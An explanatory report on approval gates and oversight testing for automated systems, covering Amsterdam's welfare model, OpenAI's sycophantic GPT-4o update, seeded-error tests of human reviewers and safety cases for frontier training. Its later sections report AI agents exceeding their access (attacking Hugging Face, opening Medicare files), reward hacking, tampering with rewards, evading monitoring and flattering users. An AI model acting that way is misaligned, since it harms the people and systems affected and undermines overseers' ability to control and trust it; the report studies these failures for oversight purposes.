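The training data came from past investigations, more than half of which were justified. But in ordinary work, caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people. To see why the difference matters, suppose a model catches 80 per cent of the applications that deserve investigation and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the others.

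| | Deserve investigation | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 past investigations | 500 | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 1,000 ordinary applications | 70 | 56 | 186 | 23% |

The model is equally good in both rows, but three-quarters of its flags are wrong when it is used on ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports concluded that Amsterdam's threshold was probably too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

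The reversed bias is harder to explain, because a change of threshold doesn't obviously account for it. Chance may have contributed. If 800 men and 800 women had applied and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a 22 per cent higher rate would mean about 98 of the women. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 15 per cent of the time even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women. A city that wants to detect such a gap should calculate in advance how many applicants the trial needs.

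The bias tests also covered only the groups testers had thought to include. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents, and that correcting for nationality had made this worse. The city confirmed that its analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

Accounts of the trial disagree on whether the model was properly compared with caseworkers. Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed each application at the same time as the model. Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the finding that the model was no better than caseworkers relies on figures from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

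The project manager, Paul de Koning, and others wanted to keep refining the model, perhaps for another 12 months. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, refused and announced the end of the pilot to the city council in November 2023. The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that stopping was also a decision, because it returned applicants to a process with its own biases. An organisation that requires a model to have no bias at all will reject even one that is fairer than its caseworkers, so it should compare a tool with what it replaces. In this case the comparison didn't justify continuing, because the model was no more effective than the existing process and people at the city couldn't say for certain that it didn't discriminate.

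Amsterdam's decision to stop worked as a gate should, but the trial's flags had real consequences for applicants. The city could have found the same faults by having the revised model score new applications for a few months while caseworkers screened them as before. Investigators would have had to check extra cases, but no one would have faced a home visit because of an untested score.

An organisation should also keep the exact data used in each test. When the city re-ran parts of its analysis for Lighthouse Reports, it could not reproduce its original split of cases into training and test data. Without that split, nobody can be certain that the model wasn't tested on cases it had been trained on.

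### The GPT-4o update

A company can also launch a product that has passed every formal test but that its own experts have doubts about. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when this was bad for them. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

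OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests before launch. Automated evaluations of the model's behaviour and of skills such as mathematics and coding generally looked good, and so did the A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small share of users who got the new version with those of other users. OpenAI also had safety tests that could block a launch, but they mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. No test before launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for the model discouraged it.

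Experienced staff at OpenAI also talk to each new model before launch, a step the company calls a "vibe check". Some of them reported that the model felt slightly off, but the numbers were favourable, and OpenAI launched it because users in the A/B test had liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI states that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a different account, based on interviews with current and former employees. It reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and opened an internal channel to discuss sycophancy. The version had won the A/B test partly because users were more likely to return to it daily.

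If nobody recognised the problem, OpenAI mainly needed a better test. But if the team recognised it and lost the argument, the team needed the power to block the launch.

Part of the cause was a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had tested the update's changes individually and each had looked beneficial, but it suspects that together they made the model sycophantic. A gate therefore has to include tests of the combined version that people will use. The A/B test did use that version, but adding more users would not have helped, because flattery counts as a success when users enjoy it.

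OpenAI saw by Sunday 27 April that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The previous version had a milder form of the same fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. An organisation should run any new test on an old version too before relying on that version as a fallback.

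Under OpenAI's new launch rule, behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality issues, can block a release just as other safety risks can. The company committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or experts' impressions, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before deployment and to consider an extra trial phase with volunteers.

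This is an improvement because it gives weight to qualitative evidence. However, the announcement doesn't name anyone who can block a launch over the objections of the people responsible for the product. Impressions can also be wrong, and letting any uneasy tester stop a launch indefinitely would give one person too much power. A workable version would let a tester's written objection delay the launch for a fixed period, say five days, while someone designs a test for the suspected fault. If the tester suspects flattery, for example, staff could give the model 200 bad business plans and count how many it praises.

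### How gates fail

The easiest way to defeat a gate is to change the pass mark after seeing the result. If the limit is 4 per cent and the overpayment tool wrongly flags 5 per cent of a group, the team can argue that the limit was always arbitrary. This argument is hard to resist because any limit is a little arbitrary. A subtler method is to keep the number and change the measure. Amsterdam's first model would have looked biased against foreigners or against the Dutch, depending on which measure the city reported.

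The agency can guard against this by sending the measure, the number and the list of groups to the chief auditor before the test. If the team later finds a real mistake in the pass mark, it can ask the committee for a new mark, but the tool must then pass a new test on fresh claims. The result that prompted the request stays in the file.

Repeated attempts weaken a pass mark even if nobody changes it. A tool with a true failure rate of 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If the team can submit ten slightly different versions, none better than the first, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent. For this reason, the project goes back to the committee after two failures, as shown in the table. Testers should also keep their cases secret, because a team that knows which cases failed can fix those and leave the underlying fault.

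Test data can differ from real cases because the organisation collected what was convenient. Records of past investigations cover only people whom someone already suspected. Closed claims leave out unresolved disputes, which may be the difficult ones. Before the test, the control unit can compare the test cases with last month's claims on a few simple measures, such as the share with irregular wages and the share that needed correction. If the shares differ widely, the testers should draw new cases or at least reweight the results to match the real mix of claims. The limited trial is still necessary because employers, claimants and benefit rules change after the data is collected.

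Deadlines can make it impractical to refuse a launch even before the approval meeting. Suppose the agency announces that the tool will launch on 1 April, ends the contract for its old software on 31 March and moves its caseworkers to other jobs. If the tool fails its trial in mid-March, the head of controls can formally refuse to approve it, but then nobody would be left to check claims, so she will probably approve it with a list of promised repairs.

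To prevent this, the agency should keep the old process staffed and funded until some months after launch, and should not announce a launch date until the tool passes its trial. A finance director will reasonably ask why the agency is paying for two systems at once. The reason is that keeping the old process allows the agency to reject the tool. If running it for an extra three months costs £200,000, the agency can put that sum in the budget when the committee first approves the project.

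## Designing and testing the human review of individual decisions

The launch gate tests the overpayment tool but not the caseworkers who will review its flags. The agency relies on these caseworkers to catch wrong flags before they become debts, so it needs to know how many they will catch. Even conscientious people can do this job badly, and a badly designed review can add more errors than it removes.

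### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which has the text as amended in July 2026, the system must enable its overseers to:

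- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse an output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

How far each of these goes depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and where people use it. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift this rule for police, migration, border and asylum work where it would be disproportionate.

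Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also suspend its use of the system if it has reason to think that following the instructions may present a risk of the kind the Act defines.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also describes a grace period for some systems already on the market.

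Article 14 doesn't specify how many errors reviewers must catch or how much time they must have for each case. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but can't tell by looking whether a tired reviewer will notice a wrong output. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily handle such a requirement. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) criticises the duty to enable awareness of automation bias for focusing on providers, which doesn't adequately address the design and working conditions that cause the bias.

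### What a reviewer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an overseer is effective only if she can change the outcome, knows enough about the situation, controls her own actions and intends to do the job properly. The paper adds that the first three conditions make her morally responsible for the result. If she lacks one of those three, blaming her for a missed error is unfair as well as useless.

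Gaube and colleagues turn these ideas into five practical preconditions, three for noticing a problem and two for acting on it. A caseworker reviewing the overpayment tool's flags would need all five.

| Precondition | What the caseworker needs | How the agency could get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Wages for each month and the date the employer reported them | The screen shows only a risk score |
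| Detection | A layout and enough time to notice an odd date | The date is in a separate program |
| Interpretation | Knowledge that a late wage report can look like hidden earnings | Training covers only how to use the software |
| Authority and ability | The right to reject a flag, and the skill to judge when to | Rejecting a flag takes a long form, and accepting it takes one click |
| A feasible intervention | Time to phone the employer before the payment changes | The system sends the debt letter overnight |

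The problem with the long form is easy to miss because the form looks like good record-keeping. Sterz and colleagues warn that overseers who must file a report after each override may accept outputs they doubt. The agency could ask caseworkers for a one-line reason whether they accept or reject a flag, so that neither choice takes less work.

Motives can also conflict. In their hiring example, one person has to reduce unfairness and invite only the best candidates. She can't do both well if correcting an unfair score means inviting somebody who looks weaker on paper. The agency would create a similar conflict if it rewarded caseworkers for the amount of debt they find.

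Having no real choice also seems to change how overseers see their job. In a drone experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the drone's crash than those who had one. This is evidence about feelings, not performance, but someone who feels that her decisions make no difference has little reason to review cases closely.

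### Experiments on reviewers

People can develop automation bias without being lazy. When a system is usually right, it makes sense for a busy person to attend to other things, and if nothing bad happens for months she may stop checking, which psychologists call learned carelessness. The output can also anchor a reviewer's judgment. According to Sterz and colleagues, a judge who sees a high risk score tends to notice the facts that fit it.

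People also make the opposite mistake, which researchers call algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine. A large experiment from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found signs of both mistakes (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). First, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants for jobs and loans. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes and played a game that measured how much of a loan they would pay back.

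The researchers trained two kinds of AI adviser on the results. The "generic" kind used gender and nationality, strongly favouring men and slightly favouring Germans. The "fair" kind used neither. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done. Of these professionals, 460 had no AI adviser, 474 had a fair one and 477 had a generic one.

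The participants ignored much of the AI's advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, barely more often than chance. They followed the fair AI no more readily than the discriminatory one. Most would have earned more by always following either one.

The advice still changed whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. The fair adviser removed the bias against men but not the bias against Italians. With the generic adviser, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians.

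Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that they had found algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Algorithm aversion describes the individual choices well, but a small influence in the same direction across thousands of choices reversed the gender gap. An organisation that looked only at how often its staff overrode the AI would have been satisfied that they were judging independently.

The researchers had also warned participants that relying on the generic adviser could lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how gender affected each grade, but the advice still influenced them. This is discouraging for a law that relies on keeping overseers aware of their biases, although the warning was about discrimination, not automation bias.

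Kaya and Bogers (2026) found that human recruiters' lists of candidates on a real recruitment platform were fairer by gender than lists made by AI alone, and that more deliberation made them fairer still. One of the two researchers works for Jobindex, a Danish recruitment company. This result and the Joint Research Centre's can both be true, because people may be fairer than an AI system and still become less fair when they follow it.

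Experienced staff can also recognise bad scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a US child-abuse hotline where a technical fault had produced wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. One likely reason is that they had heard the caller's account, which the score didn't include. Reviewers don't have this advantage if they are given only the data used to calculate the score.

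*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to give an average across many tasks. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Effect of combining human and AI (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Against humans alone | +0.64 |
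| Against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| Against the better one, where humans were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| Against the better one, where the AI was better than humans | −0.54 |

Two tasks from one research team illustrate the last two rows. When judging bird photographs, people were right 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, but together they reached 90 per cent. With fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 69 per cent, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the machine.

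These experiments predate today's models. As systems overtake people at more tasks, more reviews will resemble the hotel example. But a reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if she reliably stops the few errors that would ruin someone's life.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the discouraging average to the design of the experiments. They re-examined the 74 papers behind that average and found that a typical study gave people about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten papers included such feedback.

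Explanations of the AI's advice made no significant difference in the original analysis, but Berger and colleagues split the results by whether the explanations came with feedback. Without feedback, people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31, 95 per cent interval −0.48 to −0.11). With feedback, they performed better (*g* = 0.30), though the interval, −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback while holding everything else constant, so something else may explain the difference.

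However, researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine reported an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Feedback is worth trying, but an organisation shouldn't assume that reviewers will improve through experience alone.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 140 studies published from 2015 to October 2025, and most reported benefits from combining clinicians with AI. But the studies usually measured short-term performance on a task rather than what happened to patients. The results may also look better than those of Vaccaro and colleagues partly because of the choice of comparison, since a clinician with AI can do better than a clinician alone and still do worse than the AI alone.

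### Review as signal detection

Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring in terms of signal detection, a psychological theory of how people tell a signal from noise. A reviewer collects cues, such as a missing payslip or an odd date, until they seem strong enough to justify intervening. Because some correct outputs look suspicious and some wrong ones look fine, she will miss some errors and reject some good outputs wherever she sets her threshold for intervening.

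The reviewer's performance can be described by her hit rate and her false alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs she flags by mistake. Suppose a second tool at the benefits agency recommends accepting or refusing new claims, and 20 of its 1,000 recommendations are wrong. The reviewer has a hit rate of 70 per cent and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent.

| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer accepts it | Total |
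|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendation | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Correct recommendation | 49 | 931 | 980 |

She flags 63 recommendations and is right about 14 of them, or 22 per cent. At two minutes a case, the work takes her about 33 hours.

If each flag reverses the recommendation, the review raises the number of wrong decisions from 20 to 55, made up of the 6 errors she missed and the 49 correct decisions she reversed. The review is worthwhile only if catching an error does more than 3.5 times as much good as reversing a correct decision does harm (49 ÷ 14 = 3.5). That could be true if most of the errors she catches are wrongful refusals that would have made people lose their homes, and most of those she introduces are small payments to people who don't qualify.

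Telling her to be more careful doesn't solve this, because it may only move her threshold. The next table uses the standard model, in which the evidence for correct and wrong outputs follows two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Her ability to tell correct outputs from wrong ones is the same in every row.

| How readily she intervenes | Errors caught | Correct decisions spoiled | Wrong decisions afterwards |
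|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctantly | 9 | 10 | 21 |
| As in the example | 14 | 49 | 55 |
| Readily | 18 | 196 | 198 |

An even more reluctant reviewer, who intervened only when almost certain, could bring the total down to about 17. To reduce it much further, she would need more skill, more time or better information so that she could more reliably tell correct decisions from incorrect ones.

The effect of review also depends on the tool's accuracy. If 100 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, the same reviewer would catch 70 of them but spoil 45 correct ones, and wrong decisions would fall from 100 to 75. A reviewer who reduces errors with an inaccurate tool can therefore add errors with a more accurate one. An agency that upgrades its tool has to test its reviewers again, even if they haven't changed.

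### Testing reviewers before launch

A seeded error is an output that testers know is wrong and place among real cases to see whether reviewers catch it. The agency can rehearse with seeded errors before any reviewer's decision affects a claimant.

The control unit starts with closed claims whose correct outcomes it has confirmed. In 50 of them it replaces the recommendation with a wrong one, copying mistakes that the tool made in its trial because mistakes that testers invent tend to be too obvious. It mixes these 50 claims with others that have correct recommendations and gives them all to the people who will do the actual reviews, on the real screen and with the usual two minutes for each. The reviewers know that some recommendations are wrong, but not which ones or how many.

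If the reviewers catch 35 of the 50 errors, their estimated hit rate is 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 56 to 81 per cent. The agency therefore can't promise that they will catch 70 per cent of errors. To be reasonably sure that their true rate is above 70 per cent, the agency would need them to catch at least 42 of the 50.

How reviewers handle the correct recommendations matters just as much, because reviewers who flagged everything would catch all 50 errors. If reviewers flag 20 of 400 correct recommendations, their false alarm rate is 5 per cent, with an interval of roughly 3 to 8 per cent.

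An average catch rate can hide poor performance on the errors that matter most. Perhaps 25 of the seeded errors were obvious, such as a refusal for someone with no income, and reviewers caught 24 of them. The other 25 were plausible, such as a refusal based on a late wage report, and reviewers caught 11. The total is still 35, but the reviewers missed more than half of the plausible errors, which may well be the kind that gets past the tool's own tests.

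The test also has a much higher error rate than ordinary work, with one wrong recommendation in nine (50 in 450 cases) rather than one in 50. People who meet errors this often stay alert, so the test probably overstates how well they catch errors in ordinary work. Testing reviewers on 50 errors at the real rate would take 2,500 cases and about 83 hours of reviewing, which is feasible if ten reviewers share the work over a few weeks. Each reviewer would see only about five errors, though, so the agency would learn about the group but almost nothing about individuals, and it shouldn't use the results to rank staff.

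The same method can compare two ways of working. Suppose the agency hopes a new screen will raise the hit rate from 70 to 85 per cent. It would need about 120 seeded errors per screen to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that improvement.

### Comparing the remedies

If reviewers fail the test, managers will probably think of more training first. Training has some support, but so do several other remedies.

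| Remedy | Evidence | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the case before seeing the output | Time to think first partly counters anchoring (Sterz and colleagues); more deliberation went with fairer lists (Kaya and Bogers) | Takes longer, and people like the system less |
| Smaller caseloads | Time pressure can stop people from understanding a case or acting on it (Sterz and colleagues) | More staff, with a gain that each organisation has to measure |
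| Rotation | People are poor at long periods of passive monitoring (Gaube and colleagues), but this doesn't show how often to rotate them | More handovers |
| Second reviewers | Works in theory if the two judge independently | The second reviewer's time, and a temptation to rely on the first |
| Practice on real errors | Can help people recognise similar errors later, but results are inconsistent (Sterz and colleagues) | Needs a stock of known errors |
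| Explanations | No significant benefit on average (Vaccaro and colleagues); possibly useful with feedback (Berger and colleagues) | May do harm without feedback |

Having reviewers judge a case before seeing the tool's recommendation is the best choice for decisions that could lead to someone losing a home or a job, because the recommendation can't shape their first impression. But it also loses most of the time the tool was supposed to save. If an unaided judgment takes ten minutes, 1,000 cases take 167 hours instead of 33. The agency could use this approach only for refusals and show reviewers the recommendation first in other cases.

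Explanations have the weakest evidence relative to their popularity. They need to be paired with feedback, which some organisations can't provide. An employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed, whereas the benefits agency can eventually confirm what somebody earned. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, along with clearer guidance on when to override the system. The professionals the Joint Research Centre interviewed had asked for such guidance.

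Rotation may also help if reviewers spend part of the week deciding cases without the tool. Gaube and colleagues warn that reliance on AI can erode the expertise needed for oversight, citing a 2025 study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. A caseworker who hasn't assessed a claim herself for two years may no longer be able to tell when the tool is wrong.

A second reviewer can also catch false alarms. Instead of reversing the 63 recommendations that the first reviewer flagged, the agency sends them to an equally skilled colleague. If he judges independently, he confirms about 10 of the 14 real errors and wrongly confirms only 2 or 3 of the 49 false alarms. The agency ends with about 13 wrong decisions, compared with 55 with one reviewer and 20 with no review. The second review takes about two hours.

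This only works if he doesn't know that his colleague flagged these cases, so the agency has to mix in some that she accepted. The real gain will be smaller if the two tend to miss the same errors.

Giving people fewer cases to check can help as much as changing how they check them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which 12 experts had 20 minutes to check a language model's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline grades and the kinds of answer the model handled badly.

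Suppose a filter could pick out 200 of the agency's 1,000 recommendations, including 18 of the 20 wrong ones. The original reviewer would catch about 13 errors and wrongly overturn 9 correct decisions in under seven hours. If she instead spent ten minutes on each case, the review would take the same 33 hours as before. Nobody would see the two errors the filter missed, so she should also receive some cases at random.

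Sterz and colleagues describe a mathematical version called conformal prediction. The system gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. If the set has one answer, the system proceeds alone, and if it has several, a person picks from them. In some tasks this produced better decisions than letting the person consider every option. But the guarantee holds only on average over many cases, so it can fail badly for a small group.

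### Green's objection to oversight rules

The legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green thinks laws like Article 14 can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policy documents from around the world and compared the tasks they give people with evidence of what people can do. He found little reason to believe that reviewers can reliably correct an algorithm.

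He concludes from this that a rule requiring a human reviewer lets an agency adopt a faulty algorithm it might otherwise have had to reject, because the reviewer is supposed to catch the faults. In his view, the public then feels protected, the vendor can blame the reviewer when something goes wrong, and nobody fixes the algorithm. Sterz and colleagues also mention the irony that organisations often buy such systems because people make mistakes, then ask the same people to find the system's mistakes.

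Green would put the burden on institutions instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one in the decision and produce evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the justification and evidence, and the agency would need approval to go ahead.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed rather than hopeless, because operators have sometimes caught automated systems' errors and research has identified conditions that help them do so. The hotline study supports this, and Berger and colleagues' reanalysis suggests that experiments may have underestimated what people can learn. Green's critics can also point out that a person harmed by a decision can't wait for an institution to revise its policy.

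Mixed evidence strengthens the central part of Green's argument. If some reviews work and others don't, an agency can satisfy a law that merely requires a reviewer with either kind, and it has no grounds to assume that its own reviews work. Public approval is a weaker part of his proposal, because a popular system can still have reviewers who miss most of its errors. The researchers in The Parliament Magazine propose mandatory tests of human oversight, which would keep the reviewer but require proof that she can do the job. An agency can supply that proof cheaply with a seeded-error test, without waiting for a law.

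### When no reviewer can do the task

Reviewers may fail a test even though the task is possible. To check, the control unit can give the 14 plausible errors that the agency's reviewers missed to a few experienced investigators, mixed with correct recommendations, along with the complete files and as much time as they want. If the investigators find most of the errors, the reviewers needed more time or skill. If they find them only after phoning employers, the reviewers needed information from employers. If the investigators can't find them either, hiring more reviewers won't help.

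Some outputs are by their nature impossible for a person to check. No caseworker can tell whether a predicted 30 per cent chance that a claimant will commit fraud next year should have been 10 per cent. Other systems are too fast or too complicated for a person to check. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that real-time oversight may be infeasible where many AI agents interact, and that such systems may need guardrails built in before deployment.

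The agency can sometimes change the tool's output to something a person can verify. Instead of a fraud score, the tool could show that an employer recorded £900 in March while the claimant reported nothing. A caseworker can check this with one phone call. The tool might lose some accuracy because it could no longer use patterns that nobody can explain, but people could challenge each remaining flag.

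If this isn't possible, the choice depends on how much harm a mistake could do. The housing office can let its system sort ordinary repair requests without individual review, provided that staff check samples and tenants can complain to someone who can change the result. The organisation should then state openly that nobody reviews each decision. Where a mistake could make someone lose their home, and neither a reviewer nor a later appeal could prevent the loss, the agency shouldn't use the system for that decision. It can still use the tool to find people who may be receiving too little, since a wrong flag then takes up a caseworker's time but doesn't change the claimant's payments.

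## Checks on frontier models during training and before release

A gate at launch comes in time for the benefits agency's tool, which can't harm a claimant until the agency switches it on, but it can come too late for a frontier model. Developers train these models to work as agents that write code, run programs and use websites by themselves. An agent that reaches somebody else's computer system can do damage there even before the model is released.

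A check tied to public release does not cover models that are never released. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had built a model more capable than its Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The company has no plans to release it.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argues for earlier outside testing in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside evaluators used to receive the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo says this kind of test could not have caught the summer's worst incident, an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI hosting company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that a misaligned model used inside a company might try to corrupt the training of its successor.

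### What the developers knew, and when

| Event | When it happened | When the developer found out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent opened files in the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer | 18 June 2026 | August | At least six weeks |
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | A week after the attack ended |
| Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests | From April | After a review that began on 23 July | About three months for the earliest case |

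OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare files on 10 September, 84 days after the event. At least 44 of those days passed before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. A strict reporting deadline would have shortened only the rest of the delay, because such deadlines usually start when a company discovers the problem.

Anthropic started looking for incidents two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would have caught the incidents. Anthropic largely conceded this in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it had only reviewed a sample of the records afterwards, and it had paid least attention to tests run by outside partners.

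There may be other cases. According to ITPro, California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

### Approval to start a large training run

Many of the new checks concern reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

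*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The aviation and nuclear power industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as deploy.

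A safety case, unlike a file of test results, connects each result to a claim, so a reviewer can challenge that connection as well as the result. Here is part of an invented safety case for a training run in which a model practises fixing software.

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't reach outside systems | A team spent two weeks trying to get out and failed | Somebody adds a new tool after the test |
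| Monitors would notice an attempt | They caught 58 of 60 staged attempts | The model stops writing down its plans |
| Staff could stop the run in time | Three unannounced drills, each under ten minutes | Nobody is on duty at night |
| Training doesn't reward cheating | Reviewers checked 300 of 20,000 practice tasks | Faults in kinds of task they didn't sample |

A reviewer might question the second row. It reports that 58 of 60 attempts were caught, but monitors that miss one attempt in ten on average would do at least that well about 5 per cent of the time. She might also ask whether the staged attempts resembled anything a capable model would try.

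Under OpenAI's guidelines, several senior managers review the safety case for a training run, and each can veto the run. The reviewers include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Managers who run the training are also accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews.

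Individual vetoes are better than a majority vote because one doubtful person can stop the run. But all the reviewers work for the company, and a research head who reviews her own department's run is approving her own work, so the veto that matters is held by someone with no stake in finishing the run. The performance reviews give managers a reason to prevent incidents, but also a reason to keep them out of the records, since managers are marked down for them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI's proposal to store agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them, which would make incidents harder to hide.

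OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody predicted. The guidelines are still stricter than the company's earlier rules. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capabilities, but requires them during development only at the top level, "Critical". That rule protects outsiders during training only if staff recognise in time that a model still in training has reached the top level.

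### Tests at set points during the run

During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and can test each one. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks companies to define trigger points for tests throughout a model's life, for example by the amount of computing used, the stage of development or the number of people with access. The tests at these points can be lighter and automated. The company does a full evaluation before putting the model on the market. Independent outsiders must normally take part in it, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified.

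Companies choose which points in training trigger tests. This is reasonable given how differently they train, but it lets a company set those points far apart. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found in 2025 that leading developers' policies already provided for tests during training and set conditions for halting development.

While training Mythos Preview in February 2026, Anthropic found two signs of reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task properly. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it had learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding too many disclaimers. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared, discarding three days of training, and changed the practice environments that had taught it.

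By spring Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. An automated system flagged suspect ones, but a person had to judge each flag, and the flags piled up. Anthropic also discovered that it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning in a fraction of its runs. A model rewarded for how its reasoning reads may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while doing something else. In April Anthropic froze all changes to its main training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 per cent of them for faults and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before it was used again.

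Even so, reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, and faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. It could also add known faulty environments to the review queue, as the benefits agency does with wrong recommendations, and measure how many its reviewers approve.

To test how much harm bad training environments can do, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that models had hacked or could hack. In simulations, the resulting model attacked other organisations' systems, tampered with its own reward and tried to avoid monitoring. The same model did not go that far before this training, and neither did several publicly available Claude models. This is the developer's own research, and no sensible training run would contain such a high concentration of faulty environments,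 but it is good evidence that checking training environments is safety work.

### Approval for internal use

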